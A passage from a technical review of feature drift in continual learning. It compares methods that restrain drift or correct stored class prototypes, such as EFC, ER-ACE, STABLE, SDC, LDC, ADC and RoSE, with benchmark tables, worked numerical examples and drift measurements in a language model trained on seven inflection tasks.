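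Their full method, Elastic Feature Consolidation (EFC), also rehearses the old classes with artificial features sampled around stored prototypes. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. In the "large first task" version, the first task had half of the classes, and ten smaller tasks followed. The other version had ten equal tasks.

| Method | What it restrains | Large first task | Equal tasks |
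|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Important weights | 21.1% | 31.2% |
| LwF | Outputs | 20.7% | 32.8% |
| PASS | All feature movement | 53.4% | 30.5% |
| FeTrIL | Extractor frozen after the first task | 56.8% | 34.9% |
| EFC | Mainly movement that affects outputs | 60.9% | 43.6% |

EFC outscored a frozen extractor by 4.1 points when the first task was large and by 8.7 points when all tasks were equal in size. With equal tasks, the extractor learns less from the first task, which has only ten classes, so it gains more from changing later. Part of EFC's lead comes from correcting the stored prototypes, which accommodates drift. Without the correction, EFC scored 58.2% and 39.3%, still above the frozen extractor in both settings.

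When Magistri and colleagues combined the selective penalty with ordinary prototype rehearsal, the network learned new tasks but forgot old ones, and overall accuracy dropped. Requiring an exact match worked better with ordinary rehearsal but performed much like freezing the extractor. To benefit from the freedom that the selective penalty allows, they had to change the classification loss so that new images no longer dominated the old classes, an idea they took from Caccia and colleagues.

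### New classes that land on old ones

Caccia and colleagues traced the abrupt drift at the start of a new task to the position of the new classes. If violins are a new class and guitars an old one, the network has not yet learned to distinguish violins, so their features may land among those of guitars. In ordinary replay, the features of the old classes moved sharply within a few steps, although one might expect training to push the violins away instead.

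This follows from the usual loss. For a new image with feature vector z, one training step changes the weight vector of each old class i by −ηpᵢz, where η is the step size and pᵢ is the probability the network gives class i. Suppose a violin has the feature vector (0.5, 1.9), close to a typical guitar's (0.5, 2). With the weights from the piano example and a violin weight vector that is still zero, the network gives "guitar" a probability of 0.72. A step of size 0.1 changes the guitar weight vector from (0, 1) to about (−0.04, 0.86), which lowers the typical guitar's score from 2 to 1.71. Replayed guitars then produce a larger error, and correcting it moves their features as well.

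Caccia and colleagues left the loss on replayed images unchanged, so it still compares all classes. For incoming images they included only the classes in the current batch:

L = CE(replayed images; all classes) + CE(incoming images; current classes),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. A violin can no longer push the guitar weight vector away directly. The network learns to separate violins from guitars once some violins have entered the replay memory. This method, ER-ACE, puts no penalty on drift, so features remain free to move for other reasons.

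They compared it with ordinary replay on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, training in a single pass through the data and giving the model no task identity at test time.

| Stored images per class | Replay | ER-ACE | Replay, altered images | ER-ACE, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 35.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 26.7% | 42.6% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 49.4% | 53.7% |

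The last two columns show results with data augmentation, a standard technique in which the network trains on randomly altered copies of the images. Augmentation reduced ER-ACE's advantage from 13.5–15.9 points to 3.1–6.7 points. Augmentation limits how far a network can memorise a small replay memory, which means that other methods could provide much of the apparent benefit of limiting drift.

ER-ACE also helped when tasks blended gradually into one another. With 20 stored images per class, it scored 44.5%, compared with 32.1% for ordinary replay, so the problem is not confined to sudden switches between tasks. SS-IL, which also isolates the loss on replayed images and so separates old and new classes completely, reduced drift but learned the current task poorly, because the network had too few chances to compare new classes with old ones.

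### A pull that changes strength

The disruption after a task switch is temporary, yet methods such as EWC use a penalty of constant strength. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, vary it during training. Let θ* be the weights at the end of the previous task and ρ = ‖θ − θ*‖ the distance from them. STABLE adds a pull towards θ* to the gradient g of the new task,

g + 2λ(θ − θ*),

and adjusts λ to keep ρ near a budget τ. When ρ exceeds the budget by more than 5%, λ grows. When ρ is more than 5% below it, λ shrinks by the factor (ρ / 0.95τ)^(2 · 0.03) at each step. At half the lower limit, this is a reduction of about 4% per step. The method sets τ from the size of the updates near the end of the first task.

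Li and colleagues use a short proof to justify limiting weight changes. Suppose no class score changes by more than Cρ when the weights move a distance ρ. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by Cρ and its closest rival's rises by Cρ, so the correct class's lead shrinks by at most 2Cρ. With C = 1, a lead of 0.3 is still at least 0.1 after the weights move 0.1. The bound holds only near θ*, and the weights can move beyond the limit just after a task switch, when the risk is greatest. The bound also restarts with each task, so reductions in the lead may add up over successive tasks.

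STABLE pulls on all weights equally, as did the method that left Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network unable to learn its second task. To test whether varying the strength of the pull matters, Li and colleagues compared STABLE with a constant pull and with a hard limit, which moves the weights back to a fixed distance whenever they exceed it. They used each method to train LoRA weights on a frozen vision transformer through 50 two-class tasks from ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify photographs.

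| Restraint | Size | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pull | 0.01 | 1.3% | 59.2 |
| Constant pull | 0.1 | 36.1% | 55.9 |
| Constant pull | 1 | 56.4% | 11.1 |
| Constant pull | 10 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Hard limit | 0.01 | 53.9% | 14.7 |
| Hard limit | 0.03 | 54.6% | 21.1 |
| Hard limit | 0.06 | 22.6% | 57.7 |
| Hard limit | 0.9 | 4.5% | 87.8 |
| STABLE | Set from the first task | 62.3% | 12.1 |

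The best constant pull forgot slightly less than STABLE but scored six points lower, which suggests that STABLE's higher score came from learning new tasks better. When Li and colleagues used the same constant pull on 100 tasks from ImageNet-R, it reached 38.8%, compared with 73.1% for STABLE. STABLE had an advantage in this comparison because it calibrated its budget on the new dataset, while the constant pull kept its old coefficient.

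On the same 100 tasks, EWC and LwF collapsed to 0.6% and 0.4%. With ten tasks they had reached 60.0% and 71.7%, against 75.7% for STABLE. A poorly chosen coefficient can easily cause such a collapse, since the constant pull scored between 1.3% and 56.4% depending on its size. On the 100 tasks, adding EWC to STABLE gave 71.6% and adding LwF gave 66.2%, both below STABLE alone, but replaying 2,000 images from old tasks raised the score to 75.8%.

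Li and colleagues also trained CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text, on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on a food dataset it was not trained on fell from 88.4% to 58.7% after unrestrained training, but was 88.6% with STABLE. STABLE therefore preserved abilities that the training tasks did not cover.

### Protecting the concepts that have moved most

Drift is also uneven across classes and domains. In *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, Kong, Oh and Shin (2026) protect each class according to how far it has moved in each domain. They freeze a pretrained image network and train only a small encoder and a predictor placed after it. They use the network's attention to divide each image into a "target", mostly the regions the network attends to, and a "context", which tends to reflect background and style. The predictor learns to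 infer the target from the context.

For every combination of class and domain, such as sketches of crabs, the method stores the average context and the average target. While the network learns a later domain, the stored context passes through the current encoder and predictor, giving a vector r. The method compares r with an anchor a, the class's position just before the new domain:

drift = 1 − cos(r, a).

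The added loss is a weighted average of these drifts, with larger weights for combinations that have drifted further. In the simplest case, the weights are proportional to the drift and average 1, so drifts of 0.2 and 0.6 receive weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The method also gives high-drift domains less influence on the class prototypes. It uses the current encoder to compute the prototypes from averages stored in the frozen network's feature space, so the stored averages never go out of date.

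On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six visual styles, the method reached 61.8% with 4.0 points of forgetting. Two other methods scored higher. DUCT reached 66.4% with 4.1 points of forgetting, and a mixture-of-experts method reached 63.6% with 17.9 points. Kong and colleagues then removed one component at a time, on DomainNet and on CDDB-Hard, a benchmark for detecting fake images.

| Version | DomainNet accuracy | DomainNet forgetting | CDDB-Hard accuracy | CDDB-Hard forgetting |
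|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.8% | 4.1 | 79.4% | 6.7 |
| No drift loss | 58.2% | 14.5 | 76.8% | 7.7 |
| Equal weights in the drift loss | 58.3% | 8.6 | 78.5% | 6.9 |
| Equal weights in the prototypes | 58.8% | 7.1 | 77.7% | 7.3 |
| No prediction loss | 59.8% | 5.5 | 76.3% | 8.2 |

Protecting every combination equally reduced forgetting on DomainNet by almost six points compared with training without the drift loss, but final accuracy was unchanged. Average peak accuracy across domains, calculated by adding forgetting to final accuracy, was about 70% without the drift loss and 65% with equal protection, so poorer learning offset the reduction in forgetting. The full method also peaked at about 65% but forgot half as much. Directing protection to the concepts that had drifted furthest therefore improved retention without further reducing learning. On CDDB-Hard, the differences in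 forgetting were small, and the advantage of unequal protection was only 0.2 points.

Kong and colleagues also report that average drift at the end of DomainNet fell from 0.73 to 0.42 when they added the drift loss. This is weak evidence that the features of old images moved less, because the loss directly minimises the quantity they measured. The predictor could learn to map the stored contexts back to their anchors while the features of old images kept moving. The reduction in forgetting is better evidence because it was measured on test images.

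### What accuracy scores combine

Benchmark scores depend on much more than drift control. Pretraining can matter more than the choice of method, so ranking these methods by accuracy would mostly separate pretrained models from those trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100 in ten equal tasks, EFC trained from scratch reached 43.6%, and BFP reached 57.9% with 2,000 stored images. In Liu and Chang's trial, unprotected LoRA training on a pretrained transformer reached 82.4%, higher than the 70.7% that Gu and colleagues obtained by training a ResNet from scratch on all tasks jointly. LoRA subtraction raised the pretrained model's score to 89.1%.

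The choice of classifier can also greatly affect accuracy. Li and colleagues tested InfLoRA on 100 ImageNet-R tasks with its original linear output layer and with a classifier that compares features with class prototypes, adjusting for how the features vary. Accuracy was 38.9% with the linear layer and 72.5% with the prototype classifier. STABLE, which also used the prototype classifier, scored only 0.6 points higher than InfLoRA did with it. In Liu and Chang's trial, InfLoRA scored 60.5% on ImageNet-R with 50 tasks, 12 points lower than it scored on 100 tasks with the prototype classifier.

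Training details also affect how strong the unprotected baseline is. Unprotected LoRA reached 44.9% after 50 ImageNet-R tasks in one trial and 0.7% after 100 tasks in the other, so improvements over the baseline look much larger in the second trial. Li and colleagues also used smaller training batches for STABLE than for the baseline on ImageNet-R. Batch size cannot explain the whole effect, because STABLE scored 88.8% and unprotected LoRA 1.3% on CIFAR-100, where both used the same batch size.

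These trials rarely establish that less feature drift caused the higher accuracy. Liu and Chang tracked how first-task class averages moved, Gu and colleagues used CKA, and Li and colleagues measured distances between weights. Readers cannot tell from these results whether a method that halves feature drift also halves forgetting, or whether two methods with equal drift forget equally. To find out, researchers would have to apply several methods to the same pretrained network with the same classifier, tune them equally, and measure feature drift on the same old images.

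## Trials of methods that let features move and update what was stored

Another option is to let the features move and then correct the stored class prototypes. These methods usually assign an image to the class with the nearest prototype. After each task, the prototypes of the newest classes match the current extractor, but those of older classes are out of date. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) points out that this biases predictions towards the newest classes. Rebuffi and colleagues solved the problem in iCaRL by recomputing the prototypes from stored images. A method that stores no images has to infer how the features of old classes moved from how the features of other images moved.

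### Estimating how an old class moved

When a task ends, the designer has the old extractor, the new extractor and the new task's images. Passing image i through both extractors gives its old feature vector zᵢ, its new one zᵢ′ and its drift δᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ. In Semantic Drift Compensation (SDC), Yu and colleagues assume that an old class moved in the same way as the new images that lay near it. They shift its prototype μ by a weighted average of those images' drifts:

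Δ̂ = Σ wᵢδᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp( −‖zᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ² ).

The setting σ determines how quickly an image's influence falls with distance. After each further task, the method shifts the corrected prototype again.

Suppose training rotates all features anticlockwise by 90 degrees. The prototype for pianos is at (2, 0), so it should move to (0, 2). One new image moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a drift of (−1, 1), and another moves from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), a drift of (−1, −1). The first image was closer to the prototype, so with a small σ it receives almost all the weight. SDC then moves the prototype to (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the correct position, compared with 2.83 without correction. The shift is too short because the prototype is twice as far from the centre of rotation as the first image, so it should move twice as far. A larger σ doesn't help here. With σ = 1, the second image receives 12%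 of the weight and the prototype ends up at (1, 0.76), slightly further from the correct position.

In *Bring Evanescent Representations to Life in Lifelong Class Incremental Learning*, Toldo and Ozay replaced the fixed formula with small trained networks. One network learns how the features of new images change during a task and applies the same change to the old prototypes. Another learns how the features of new classes relate to the old prototypes. The method updates the prototypes throughout training and draws artificial features around them to rehearse the old classes. Errors in these updates can therefore affect both what the extractor learns and how the finished model classifies.

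Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, used a simpler learned correction. After each task, they fit one matrix M by minimising the average of

‖Mzᵢ − zᵢ′‖²

over the new images, and then replace each old prototype μ with Mμ. This map runs from old features to new ones, the reverse of the map in Backward Feature Projection. In the example, the two images determine M completely. It sends every point (a, b) to (−b, a), so the prototype lands exactly on (0, 2).

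Learnable Drift Compensation (LDC) needs no labels to fit the map. On CIFAR-100, a plain linear map gave a final accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 43.7% for a two-layer network and 41.2% for a linear map followed by a ReLU. One possible reason is that a linear map sends the average of a set of points to the average of the mapped points, which other functions generally don't do. Squaring, for example, sends the average of 1 and 3 to 4, but the average of their squares is 5.

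Goswami and colleagues kept the idea of shifting each prototype but measured the drift at the prototype's own position. For each old class, they take the 100 new images whose old features lie closest to the prototype. They then alter the pixels x in steps,

x ← x − α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖, with L = ‖f_old(x) − μ‖²,

where f_old is the old extractor, ∇L is the slope of L with respect to the pixels and α is the step size. After three steps, they keep the images that the old model now assigns to the target class, pass them through both extractors and shift the prototype by their average drift. In the example, an altered image with old features (2, 0) would move to (0, 2) if it followed the rotation, which gives the correct shift of (−2, 2).

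These altered images are adversarial examples, inputs changed so that a network misclassifies them. The old extractor may give an altered photograph of a violin the features of a piano, but the new extractor might give it quite different features. Goswami and colleagues found that images closer to the old prototype under the old extractor also tended to be closer to the class's true average under the new one. They attribute this to distillation, which keeps the two networks similar. Their method, Adversarial Drift Compensation (ADC), may therefore work less well when the network changes freely. ADC added about 3% to the computation needed for training on ten CIFAR-100 tasks.

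### Comparison with prototypes recomputed from old data

Gomez-Villa and colleagues recomputed the old prototypes from all the old training images with the current extractor to find out how much a perfect correction could achieve. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, using LwF for training with labels and CaSSLe for training without them. For classes from the first few tasks, recomputing the prototypes closed a large part of the accuracy gap between keeping them fixed and training jointly on all tasks. LDC also improved accuracy by a large amount, but less than recomputing the prototypes did.

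The group concluded that the features had lost very little of what the old tasks needed. That conclusion applies to training with LwF or CaSSLe, which both restrain drift. Recomputing the prototypes requires labelled old images, as a linear probe does, so Hess and colleagues' objection to probes applies here too. The features may suit old classes partly because later tasks taught similar ones. The source of the features doesn't affect whether a better correction would raise accuracy.

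The two groups, which share several members, tested their corrections under nearly identical conditions. Both trained with LwF on ten equal tasks and averaged final accuracy over five runs with different class orders.

| Prototypes | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moved | 40.5% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| SDC | 40.6% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| ADC | 45.4% | 32.7% | 47.6% |
| LDC | 45.4% | 34.2% | 51.4% |

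Elastic Feature Consolidation, which combines its drift penalty with a prototype update of its own, reached 34.1% on Tiny ImageNet and 47.3% on ImageNet-100.

SDC made almost no difference in this comparison, although it had worked well in its original trial. In that trial, Yu and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on six tasks of bird species, using a triplet loss, which is similar to the contrastive loss described earlier. SDC raised final accuracy from 37.4% to 49.3% without any other protection against forgetting. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the later failure to larger drift, since a network that starts from scratch with a small first task has to change its features more.

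Pretraining doesn't guarantee that SDC will work. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on car models split into ten tasks, accuracy was 53.4% with unmoved prototypes, 53.3% with SDC and 62.9% with LDC. LDC's map in this test was a two-layer network.

Another baseline stores a few images per class and averages their current features to approximate each prototype. ADC scored higher than this baseline when the baseline stored 20 images per class on CIFAR-100 and 50 on Tiny ImageNet. LDC roughly matched the baseline with 20 images per class on both datasets and did slightly worse on ImageNet-100. These comparisons use the stored images only to recompute prototypes. A designer can also replay them during training, which improves the features.

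Goswami and colleagues also compared each class's estimated drift with its true drift, which they calculated from the old data. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the cosine similarity for SDC centred on about 0.15 after the second task. Some classes had negative values, so their corrections pointed away from the true drift. For ADC, the cosine similarity was about 0.9 at first, and its average fell to 0.7 by the later tasks.

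The errors at these cosines are larger than a reader might expect. If the cosine is c, a shift of the best possible length still leaves an error of √(1 − c²) times the length of the true drift. The error is 44% of that length for a cosine of 0.9, 71% for 0.7 and 99% for 0.15. The actual error may be larger, because the cosine doesn't measure length. In the rotation example, SDC's shift of (−1, 1) has a cosine of 1 with the true drift of (−2, 2), but covers only half the distance.

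### Correcting the spread of a class

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) explains that all these methods estimate a function on the new images and apply it to the old prototypes. The function is a shift in SDC and ADC and a trained map in LDC. Some newer methods update a class's spread as well as its average in the same way.

Classifiers such as FeCAM use each class's covariance matrix Σ to judge distance, because a feature vector two units from the average may be typical in a direction where the class varies widely and unusual in one where it varies little. A shift leaves Σ unchanged, but a linear map M changes it to MΣMᵀ. Suppose the piano features have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. After the 90-degree rotation, the variance is 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. A shift could move the stored average exactly to (0, 2), but the stored covariance would still have the old variances.

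AdaGauss, one of the methods that *Two-Way Is Better Than One* covers, represents each old class as a Gaussian distribution. It samples feature vectors from this distribution and passes them through a trained map, which updates the class's spread as well as its average. Mapping the vectors before averaging them also avoids the error of applying a nonlinear map to an average.

*Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) introduces HopDC, which moves artificial vectors without training a map. It passes a set of unlabelled reference images through both extractors. It then shifts each artificial vector by a weighted average of the reference images' drifts, giving more weight to images whose old features were more similar to that vector. Vectors of the same class can shift by different amounts, so the class's spread can change. HopDC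 still relies on SDC's assumption that images with similar old features drift in similar ways.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning*, correct the averages afterwards but restrain the spread during training. They train LoRA weights on a pretrained vision transformer and use SDC's formula for the averages. For the spread, they take pairs of new images from the same class and compute

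d(z₁, z₂) = √( (z₁ − z₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z₁ − z₂) ),

where Σ is the covariance of that class under the old extractor. Training penalises any change in this distance between the old features and the new ones. After each task, they draw artificial features from the stored averages and covariances of all classes and retrain the output layer on them.

On ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, final accuracy was 79.4% for the basic version, 80.8% with corrected averages, 80.7% with the penalty on spread and 81.6% with both. The group attributes these gains jointly to each component and the retrained output layer, so the retraining may account for part of them. The penalty acts only on new classes, so it protects the stored covariances only if the old classes keep their spread whenever the new ones do.

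### Estimating drift from test images

Unlike the new task's training images, the images that a finished model has to classify include old classes. Lu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution*, use these images to estimate the drift. Their method, RoSE, passes each test image through the old and new extractors and keeps the most recent 3,000 pairs of feature vectors. If the rows of X and Y hold the old and new vectors, the best linear map is

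W = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY.

RoSE moves the old prototypes with this map before it classifies, and it needs no labels for the test images. The first few images are not enough to determine the map, so the method initially fills X with artificial vectors close to the stored prototypes.

Lu and colleagues compared RoSE with earlier methods on ten-task versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. As before, a large first task contains half of all the classes. FeCAM, in the last row, is the method with a frozen extractor.

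| Method | CIFAR-100, equal tasks | CIFAR-100, large first task | ImageNet-100, equal tasks | ImageNet-100, large first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | 41.4% | 34.4% | 32.9% | 18.5% |
| ADC | 46.5% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 37.0% |
| LDC | 45.5% | 44.8% | 50.9% | 42.9% |
| RoSE | 53.5% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 69.6% |
| FeCAM | 33.8% | 62.1% | 43.0% | 70.9% |

ADC and LDC beat the frozen extractor on both datasets when the tasks were equal in size, but lost to it by at least 17 points when the first task was large. Yu and colleagues had already noticed that this baseline was strong. In their tests with a large first task, freezing the network gave 46.3% on CIFAR-100 and 50.5% on ImageNet-100, and methods without stored images did not clearly improve on those results.

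Lu and colleagues suggest that drift is less pronounced after a large first task, so correcting it gains less. This can't be the whole explanation, because small drift should have left ADC and LDC close to the frozen extractor rather than far below it. These methods may lack suitable data, since each task after a large first one supplies images of only about five classes, from which they have to estimate how 50 or more classes have moved.

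RoSE's large lead over LDC may come from its use of unlabelled test images of old classes, which the other corrections do not have, from the additional contrastive loss that Lu and colleagues used to train its network, or from both. Their drift measurements are more direct evidence that the test images help. After the last of ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks, the cosine between estimated and true drift was above 0.95 for almost every class with RoSE, compared with about 0.7 for ADC and LDC and 0.35 for SDC.

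Even so, RoSE's accuracy on that sequence was only 53.5%. A cosine of 0.95 leaves at least 31% of the drift uncorrected, so misplaced prototypes may explain some of the errors. Better prototype positions alone would not fix the others, which probably come from overlapping classes or from the nearest-prototype rule.

The method also depends on which images arrive. In one test, Lu and colleagues supplied test images from only 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on those classes rose from 49.1% to 50.5%, while accuracy on the other 50, measured separately, fell from 56.8% to 54.4%. The loss was small, so images of some classes evidently provide much of the information needed to correct others. The method also requires keeping the old extractor in use, and the average time per image rose from 7.6 to 13.6 milliseconds.

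### When images go to the wrong task

A classifier can compare old and new classes badly even if it doesn't use stored averages. Larue (2026) studied this problem in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, using networks trained with the growing simplex of Wang and colleagues, described earlier. That method assigns an image to the class whose simplex vertex is closest in direction to the image's feature vector.

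On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 200 images stored for replay, accuracy was 85.5% when the network was given the task and 41.7% when it was not. Without the task, the network predicted a class from the correct task for only 42.8% of test images. It chose the correct class for about 97% of those images, so almost all of its errors were classes from the wrong task. Larue calls this problem routing drift. The original classifier has no prototypes, so moved prototypes did not cause the problem.

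The failure did not show on the stored images because the network had trained on them repeatedly and assigned almost all of them to the correct task. When Larue used these images to fit a correction to each task's scores, accuracy on the test images fell from 41.7% to 29.9%.

Larue's own repair fits a linear map on new and replayed images and uses it to move the old class averages (prototypes). It then measures how close a test image is to each average, relative to the spread of that class, and combines this measure with the original simplex score. The network itself does not change. The table compares the simplex score with the combined score, averaged over three runs. The middle column shows a simpler classifier that picks the nearest moved average and ignores spread.

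| Dataset and stored images | Simplex score | Nearest moved prototype | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 66.1% | 63.5% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 72.2% | 66.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 41.7% | 43.6% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 48.7% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 | 25.8% | 28.7% | 31.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 500 | 26.6% | 29.6% | 32.2% |

Moved prototypes alone were more accurate than the simplex on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet but less accurate on CIFAR-10. The combined score was the most accurate in every row. On CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images, giving every class the same spread reduced the combined accuracy from 49.7% to 44.5%, so information about each class's spread contributed much of the gain.

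These results don't show how much moving the prototypes contributed. Larue's version "without transport" replaces each class average with its simplex vertex, but the relevant comparison would have left the average at its old position. The repair is also partial, since 48.6% of test images were still assigned to the wrong task on CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images.

### Why corrections fail

New images can only show how features move in the directions those images occupy. Suppose the features rotate by 90 degrees again, but the new images move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and from (3, 0) to (0, 3). Both start on the horizontal axis, so they contain no information about how the vertical direction moves. A guitar prototype at (0, 2) should move to (−2, 0). But many linear maps fit the new images perfectly, and a fit with a slight penalty on large weights sends the prototype to (0, 0). More images along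 the same line would not correct the error.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues say LDC falls short of recomputed prototypes because of this kind of bias in the new data. ADC tries to avoid the bias by altering images to bring them near each old prototype, but the images often miss the target. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, an average of only 59 of the 100 altered images per class reached it.

Correcting the prototypes can reduce accuracy. Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 without labels, then computed the prototypes from the 0.8% of images that had labels, about four per class. With the training method PFR, accuracy was 20.5% with uncorrected prototypes, 18.6% with LDC and 16.2% with SDC. The scarcity of labels can't be the only cause, since LDC raised accuracy from 19.4% to 27.0% under the same conditions when the training method was CaSSLe. With labels for a quarter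 of the images, LDC raised accuracy with PFR from 25.7% to 33.4%.

Errors also accumulate over tasks. In a ten-task sequence, a prototype from the first task goes through nine corrections, each starting from the result of the last. Suppose the true movement at task t is a linear map M, the estimate is M̂, and μ̂ is the prototype before the correction. Its error e then becomes

e_new = M e_old + (M̂ − M) μ̂.

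The true map M transforms the old error, stretching it if M stretches features in that direction. Each correction then adds a new estimation error. If M preserves lengths and each new error has length 0.1, the total error after nine corrections is 0.9 if all the errors point in the same direction and 0.3 if they are at right angles to one another.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between corrected and recomputed prototypes on CIFAR-100. For SDC, the distances centred on about 0.1 after the second task and grew for many classes as training continued. For LDC, most were still between 0 and 0.05 after the last task, so errors need not grow quickly when each correction is accurate.

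No correction can restore a distinction that the features have lost. In the earlier example where pianos and guitars merged, recomputing the prototypes from every old photograph would put both at the same point, and the classifier could not tell the two classes apart. An imperfect correction might leave the prototypes apart, but the photographs would still have identical features, so the classifier would do no better. Larue's repair has the same limit and cannot help when the network confuses classes within a task.

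Designers therefore usually combine prototype correction with some restraint on drift. Yu and colleagues tested prototype correction and one such restraint, EWC, separately and together on six-task sequences of birds and flowers, using the pretrained network described above.

| Method | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.4% | 29.1% |
| SDC only | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| EWC only | 54.2% | 79.6% |
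| EWC and SDC | 56.4% | 83.9% |
| Extractor frozen after the first task | 50.3% | 76.9% |

On flowers, SDC alone recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy, while EWC prevented most of the loss. Adding SDC to EWC still gained 4.3 points, and the combination beat the frozen extractor on both datasets. SDC alone may have done poorly because unrestrained training had merged the flower classes or because SDC had estimated their movement badly. Testing the same network with recomputed prototypes would distinguish these explanations.

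## Drift in language models trained on one task after another

Most of the networks in those trials sorted images into a few hundred classes at most. A language model predicts each token, a word or part of one, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and it starts with general abilities that later training data may not cover. Training it on a sequence of tasks can therefore damage those abilities as well as its performance on earlier tasks. Wu's language-model experiments measured drift separately for the general abilities and the earlier tasks.

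### Seven languages and three places to store them

Wu used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Wu trained it on seven word-inflection tasks, in this order: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. Each task had 5,000 training examples, and the model never returned to an earlier task. Wu ran the sequence three times, changing a different part of the model each time.

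- **Shared adapter:** One LoRA adapter kept training through all seven tasks, while the original weights stayed frozen.
- **Merged adapters:** Each task had a new LoRA adapter, which Wu added permanently to the model's weights before the next task.
- **Memory:** The model has a built-in table of 320 million rows. It looks up rows by pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens and reads them at its second layer. Training changed only the rows that the current task's text used, which came to 0.21% of the table over all seven tasks.

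The output layer stayed fixed in all three runs. After each task, Wu recorded the feature vectors that reach this layer at the end of the prompt for 128 maths problems and 64 programming problems. The table gives their relative drift from the original model.

| | Shared adapter | Merged adapters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, after one task | 46% | 45% | 25% |
| Maths, after seven tasks | 97% | 64% | 26% |
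| Code, after one task | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| Code, after seven tasks | 39% | 35% | 15% |

The two adapter methods are identical during the first task, so their drift should match there, and it nearly does. Later they diverge. Wu's explanation starts from the product BA that an adapter adds to the weights. If a later task changes both matrices of a shared adapter, the product changes by

(B + δB)(A + δA) − BA = δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA.

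The first two terms change how the adapter uses the information stored in A and B during earlier tasks. A merged adapter leaves the earlier products unchanged and adds a new one. The new product can still shift the features of old inputs, because it acts on them too.

### Steps that cancel

The total displacement of an input's feature vector is the sum of the steps v₁, …, v₇ that it took during the seven tasks. Wu compares the squared length of the total with the squared lengths of the steps:

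R = ‖v₁ + … + v₇‖² / (‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v₇‖²),

with numerator and denominator each summed over all inputs. If the steps are at right angles, R is 1. Seven equal steps in the same direction give 7, and steps that return to the start give 0. On maths problems, R was 0.56 for the shared adapter, 0.41 for merged adapters and 0.15 for the memory.

The memory's later updates kept moving the features, even though its total drift was low. After the first task, each further task moved them by about 26% of their original length on average, roughly as far as they already were from their starting point, but they got no further away. If the memory's steps had been at right angles to one another, the total drift would have been 69% rather than 26%.

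Wu concludes that the memory's effect on the original model stays bounded and that new knowledge should go only into the table. The evidence for a bound comes from one sequence of seven similar tasks, and it might not hold for tasks that rewrite different rows or for a much longer sequence.

Changes to the table also affected layers well beyond the one that reads it. Drift on maths problems was zero at the first layer, 9% at layer 24 and 35% at layer 36, although every weight in those layers was frozen. Null-space projection limits the effect of weight changes on old inputs, so it would have nothing to correct in these layers, where only the inputs changed. An input that reads no altered row keeps exactly the same features throughout the network. The median maths problem drifted by 13%, so most problems must have read at least one altered row.

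### Drift and general ability

The original model solved 71 of the 128 maths problems. It solved 32 after training with the shared adapter, 94 with merged adapters and 68 with the memory. On the 64 programming problems, the original model solved 51, the shared-adapter version solved 52, and the other two solved 55 each. Maths accuracy rose with merged adapters even though they moved the maths features more than twice as far as the memory did.

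Most of the differences in maths scores come from how often the scoring program could find a final answer. It found one in 72 of the original model's outputs and in 32, 95 and 69 of the trained versions' outputs. For each model, at most one of these answers was wrong. The score changes therefore don't show whether drift made the model better or worse at mathematics.

### How drift changes the lead of the right token

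Wu's margin identity applies the rule from the piano example to tokens. Let y be the right next token, i a rival, and a = A_y − A_i the difference between their output vectors. If later training moves the feature vector from z to z + δ and leaves the output layer unchanged, the lead m of y over i becomes

m′ = ⟨a, z + δ⟩ + b_y − b_i = m + ⟨a, δ⟩.

The identity involves no approximation, so it holds for large movements too. Because δ is a sum of steps, the effect of each later task can also be calculated separately:

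m′ = m + ⟨a, v₁⟩ + ⟨a, v₂⟩ + …

Suppose the right token leads by 3 and a is (2, 0). One task moves the feature vector by (−1, 3), which cuts the lead to 1. The next moves it by (0.4, −3), which raises the lead to 1.8. The first move has length 3.16, more than twice the safe distance m/‖a‖ = 1.5, but the right token stays ahead because most of the movement is perpendicular to a.

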